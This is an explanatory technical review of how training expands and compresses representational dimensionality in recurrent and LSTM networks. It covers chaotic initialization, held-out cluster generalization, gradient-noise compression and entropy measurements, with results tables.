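The final effective dimensionality depends more on the number of classes than on the number of clusters. With 200-dimensional inputs, Farrell found that it increased with the number of classes but not with the number of clusters per class. In networks trained on handwritten digits, it fell to about the number of digit classes (10) by step 10, a pattern that resembles neural collapse.

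### What the held-out clusters measure

To test how well the representation generalizes, Farrell trained a new readout on 816 activity patterns from 48 of the clusters and tested it on 204 patterns from the other 12. With 200-dimensional inputs, a readout of the untrained network separated the 48 clusters perfectly but did not generalize well to the other 12. In the trained network, accuracy on the held-out clusters rose from step to step until it was perfect.

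The network had already learned the labels of all 60 clusters, including the 12 that the new readout was not trained on, so this result does not mean that the network can classify clusters it has never encountered. The labels are random, so a new cluster's position gives no information about its class, and no classifier could average better than 50 percent on such clusters.

The test therefore measures whether the network has grouped the clusters by class. If all clusters of a class produce similar activity, a readout trained on some of them can classify the rest. This would be useful to an animal that had already learned which stimuli belong together and then had to learn a new response to each group, because it could practice the response on a few stimuli and extend it to the others. The cross-condition generalization measure in the monkey experiments tests a similar ability.

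Accuracy on new members of familiar clusters is a separate measure, which the table reports as the networks' test accuracy. It is a fairly mild test because the members of a cluster are so similar. If the network compresses each cluster further, the readout should tolerate more noise, but these experiments did not vary the input noise.

Compression usually accompanied better generalization to the held-out clusters. Strongly chaotic networks generalized better and more consistently when all units received the two-dimensional input than when only two units did, and only the first condition produced clear compression. Farrell takes this as a sign that compression improves generalization. But the conditions also differ in how the input enters the network, and the networks without clear compression still generalized fairly well.

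In a more direct experiment, Farrell first trained VGG-11, a feedforward image network, to increase its effective dimensionality without using class labels, and then trained it normally on CIFAR-10 photographs. The extra dimensionality disappeared after one pass through the photographs, and the network became no more accurate than one without this preparation. The experiment can't show what would happen if the extra dimensions remained throughout training.

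### What chaos contributes

Strong random connections make the network chaotic and push its units into the curved part of the tanh function, where they can combine inputs nonlinearly. This comparison does not separate these two effects.

The third condition illustrates the second effect. In the edge-of-chaos network, a typical random connection has a strength of 0.014 before training. Over the nine steps after the input, the two input units together change another unit's activity by only about 0.1, a range in which tanh is almost linear. Most units therefore carry little more than the sum of the two input units' contributions. As with linear mixed selectivity, such sums can't solve problems like XOR.

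In the strongly chaotic network, a typical connection has a strength of 0.18. The other units amplify small activity by a factor of about 2.7 per step, so many units reach the curved part of tanh within about three steps. The network can then produce nonlinear combinations before training changes any weights.

Keup and colleagues argue that chaos helped these networks because, according to their theory, it separates the clusters before it mixes them. Training then has to group the separated clusters by class, which random connections can't do.

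The edge-of-chaos network's failure to expand also depends on the error measure used in training. With squared error instead of cross-entropy (which is based on the probability that the network assigns to the correct class), it did learn to expand two-dimensional inputs from 60 clusters. The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight change, also affects dimensionality. When all units received the two-dimensional input, doubling the rate could strongly reduce the expansion in the strongly chaotic network. Halving it made the later compression much weaker. Farrell chose the rate that gave roughly the best accuracy.

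Strong chaos also helped the network adapt when the task changed. After ten passes of training with 200-dimensional inputs, Farrell replaced all the clusters and assigned new labels. The strongly chaotic network returned to perfect accuracy sooner than the edge-of-chaos network. Farrell suggests that the edge-of-chaos network had brought the members of each class so close together that they were harder to separate again under new labels.

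The strongly chaotic networks changed their representations even though the readout could already separate the classes. Farrell, Recanatesi and Shea-Brown (2023), in *From lazy to rich to exclusive task representations in neural networks*, describe two ways to learn a task. In *lazy* learning, the internal representation changes little and the network learns mainly by adjusting the readout. In *rich* learning, the internal representation comes to reflect the task. Strong initial weights favor lazy learning, but the strongly chaotic networks' improvement on held-out clusters shows that their learning was partly rich.

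Clark, Bordelon and colleagues (2026), in *Structure, disorder, and dynamics in task-trained recurrent neural circuits*, developed a theory in which the amount that training changes the recurrent connections can be varied. At one extreme, the network is a reservoir, whose recurrent connections stay fixed. As training changes these connections more, the activity of nonlinear networks shifts from high-dimensional chaos to ordered, low-dimensional dynamics. The theory concerns networks that produce a target signal rather than classify inputs. In the classification networks, activity can be compressed at the moment of readout without chaos disappearing entirely.

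### How noisy updates can compress activity

To explain why training removes dimensions that do no harm, Farrell analyzed a network with one hidden layer of linear units. Its activity is h = Wx + b, and its output is r · h, where r holds the readout weights. If e is the output minus its target, gradient descent changes W by

−η × e × r xᵀ,

where η is the learning rate. This moves the activity patterns only along r. If r stays fixed, variation at right angles to it never shrinks, however long the training lasts.

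Noise in r changes this. Suppose a pattern has the correct output and a value of 1 along some direction perpendicular to r. If noise adds 0.1 to the readout weight along that direction, the output becomes 0.1 too high, and the update reduces the error by lowering the pattern's value. If the noise is −0.1, the output is 0.1 too low, and the update again lowers the value, which raises the output because the weight is now negative. With η = 0.1 and an input of length 1, each update removes 0.1 percent of this irrelevant value, so 1,000 updates leave about 37 percent.

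The same effect appears in the average error. If independent noise of variance σ² disturbs each readout weight, the average squared error for a target o is

(o − r · h)² + σ² |h|².

The second term penalizes all activity. Activity along r also helps the output match the target, which can outweigh the penalty. Activity in other directions only adds to the penalty, so the best solution for linear units has no activity in those directions. Units that cannot have negative activity may still have some, because their contributions in those directions can't always cancel.

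In actual training, the noise comes from the random batches, since each batch shifts the readout weights a little differently. Farrell calculated the effect of two updates with one input each, under simplifying assumptions about the weights. On average, variation at right angles to the readout is multiplied by

1 − η³ s⁴ E (w² + |r|²),

where s² is the variance of each input value, E is the average squared error and w is the input weight for that direction. The effect is therefore weaker when the error is small. With η = 0.01 and all the other quantities equal to 1, two updates remove only two millionths of the variation, so halving it would take about 700,000 updates. The recurrent networks compressed 200-dimensional inputs within 960 updates. The formula therefore shows that random batches can cause compression, but not that they cause enough of it to explain the results.

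Another difficulty is that the formula describes plain stochastic gradient descent, which produced no significant compression in Farrell's simulations. Farrell found clear compression only with training methods such as RMSprop, which divides each weight's change by the recent typical size of its gradient.

A control experiment compared updates based on one input with updates based on all 200 training inputs, which contain no noise from random batches. The learning rate was the same in both cases. The results for recurrent networks with 200-dimensional inputs were:

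| Units and error measure | One input per update | All inputs per update |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, squared error | Compression | No compression |
| tanh, squared error | Compression | Much weaker compression |
| tanh, cross-entropy | Compression | Compression |

The first two rows support the idea that noise drives compression. But noise was not necessary in the third row, which is the combination used in the main experiments. Farrell suggests that the flat ends of tanh may cause the compression there. Cross-entropy keeps falling as the outputs for the two classes move further apart, even when every input is already on the correct side of the boundary. Training could therefore push many units toward +1 or −1, where small differences between members of a class disappear.

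*KPFlow* (Hazelden, Driscoll and colleagues, 2025) gives an explanation that does not rely on noise. Gradient descent changes each connection by an amount that depends on the error signal at the receiving unit and the activity of the sending unit. The effect of this change on another input, or at another time, depends on how similar the activity is to the activity that produced the change. If the activity and inputs vary in only a few directions, one update can therefore change the dynamics in only a few independent ways.

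The test used 500 recurrent networks that had to remember two positions on a circle and report them after a delay. The part of the calculation that depends on these similarities had only about seven effective dimensions, even with the strongest initial connections. The part that describes how a small change spreads through the network over time had many more. Networks with stronger initial connections learned faster and ended with higher-dimensional activity, which agrees with the benefit of chaos in the classification task. A limit on what training can change explains why training adds few dimensions more directly than it explains why the initial dimensions disappear.

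### Compression that spreads back from the last step

When inputs keep arriving until the end of a sequence, a network that compresses its activity too early can lose information it still needs. Kopp, Pernkopf and Geiger (2026), in *Compression Through Time*, studied this problem in long short-term memory (LSTM) networks. They rounded each unit's output to −1 or +1, so a layer of ten units could produce only 1,024 patterns. That was few enough to estimate the *entropy* of the patterns directly from how often each one occurred. Entropy is higher when the network uses more patterns and uses them more evenly.

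Entropy differs from effective dimensionality because it does not depend on the positions of the patterns. Suppose a layer uses eight patterns equally often. The participation ratio is 3 if they are the eight combinations of three units while all other units stay constant, and 7 if they are all equally far apart, but the entropy is the same in both cases. Each LSTM unit also has an internal memory that was not rounded, so the measured entropy does not include all the information the network stores.

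On some datasets, entropy rose during the first part of a sequence and then fell over several steps before the end. Kopp and colleagues propose that the fall starts with the readout. Cross-entropy training pushes the network toward producing the same pattern at the last step for all members of a class, much as in neural collapse. Because an LSTM uses the same weights at every step, a change that compresses the last pattern also affects earlier steps with similar activity and input.

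They tested this with artificial sequences of 150 steps from two classes. Some networks received an extra signal that marked the end of the sequence but gave no information about its class:

| End signal | Entropy at step 140 | Entropy at step 150 | Training passes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 3.5 | 97 |
| Last step only | 5.2 | 3.4 | 53 |
| Last 10 steps | 5.3 | 2.5 | 59 |

The last column gives the average number of passes through the training data before accuracy exceeded 98 percent of its maximum. With an end signal, the network could compress its patterns at the end without compressing them as much beforehand. Training also took fewer passes on average, although the number varied widely among the five networks without a signal.

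Another experiment supports the idea that compression spreads to similar steps. Kopp and colleagues replaced random stretches of the sequences with noise that gave no information about the class. Networks trained on sequences that ended with an informative stretch compressed their activity during informative stretches in general, and the pattern reversed when the training sequences ended with noise.

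In *A unified theory of feature learning in RNNs and DNNs*, Bauer, Fischer and colleagues (2026) identify a related effect of shared weights. In their theory, recurrent networks develop correlated representations at different steps once the learning signal is strong enough to overcome the randomness of the weights, but networks with separate weights for each layer do not.

The same reasoning may explain part of the difference between the classification networks with 200-dimensional inputs. The stable network's activity hardly changes once it reaches a fixed point, so compression at step 10 persists at later steps. The chaotic network's activity keeps changing, which could make it easier to confine compression to a few steps.

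To find out whether compression affects accuracy, Kopp and colleagues trained small LSTMs with ten units per layer on four datasets. These consisted of handwritten digits drawn as pen strokes, sequences of satellite measurements, the electricity use of household devices, and short artificial sequences. The table gives the average test accuracy in percent:

| Dataset | One layer, no signal | One layer, end signal | Two layers, no signal | Two layers, end signal |
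|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen strokes | 90.7 | 91.1 | 94.0 | 94.1 |
| Satellite measurements | 82.3 | 81.1 | 82.1 | 82.1 |
| Electrical devices | 60.8 | 61.4 | 65.4 | 67.0 |
| Artificial sequences | 96.7 | 97.1 | 97.3 | 97.5 |

The end signal usually raised accuracy slightly, but it lowered accuracy for one-layer networks on the satellite data. Adding the signal does not isolate the effect of compression, because it may help a network use its units for memory during the sequence and for classification at the end, even if the average entropy stays the same.

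Entropy gives a more direct comparison. Kopp and colleagues averaged it over all steps and correlated it with test accuracy across networks trained on the same data:

| Dataset | One layer | Two layers |
|---|---|---|
| Pen strokes | 0.44 | 0.15 |
| Satellite measurements | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Electrical devices | 0.03 | 0.31 |
| Artificial sequences | 0.39 | 0.07 |

All eight correlations are positive, and five are statistically significant, so networks that compressed less tended to be more accurate. This is consistent with the idea that long compression uses up memory that a small network needs. But the correlations don't establish the cause, since a network that learned the task poorly for some other reason might also use fewer patterns.

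Kopp and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that compression could improve accuracy in larger networks, where it would remove irrelevant variation without using up scarce memory. Their networks had too few units for the harder tasks, and adding a second layer improved accuracy on the electrical devices by about 5 points. An experiment that varied the number of units and the amount of compression separately could show whether the correlation between entropy and accuracy becomes negative when memory is plentiful.
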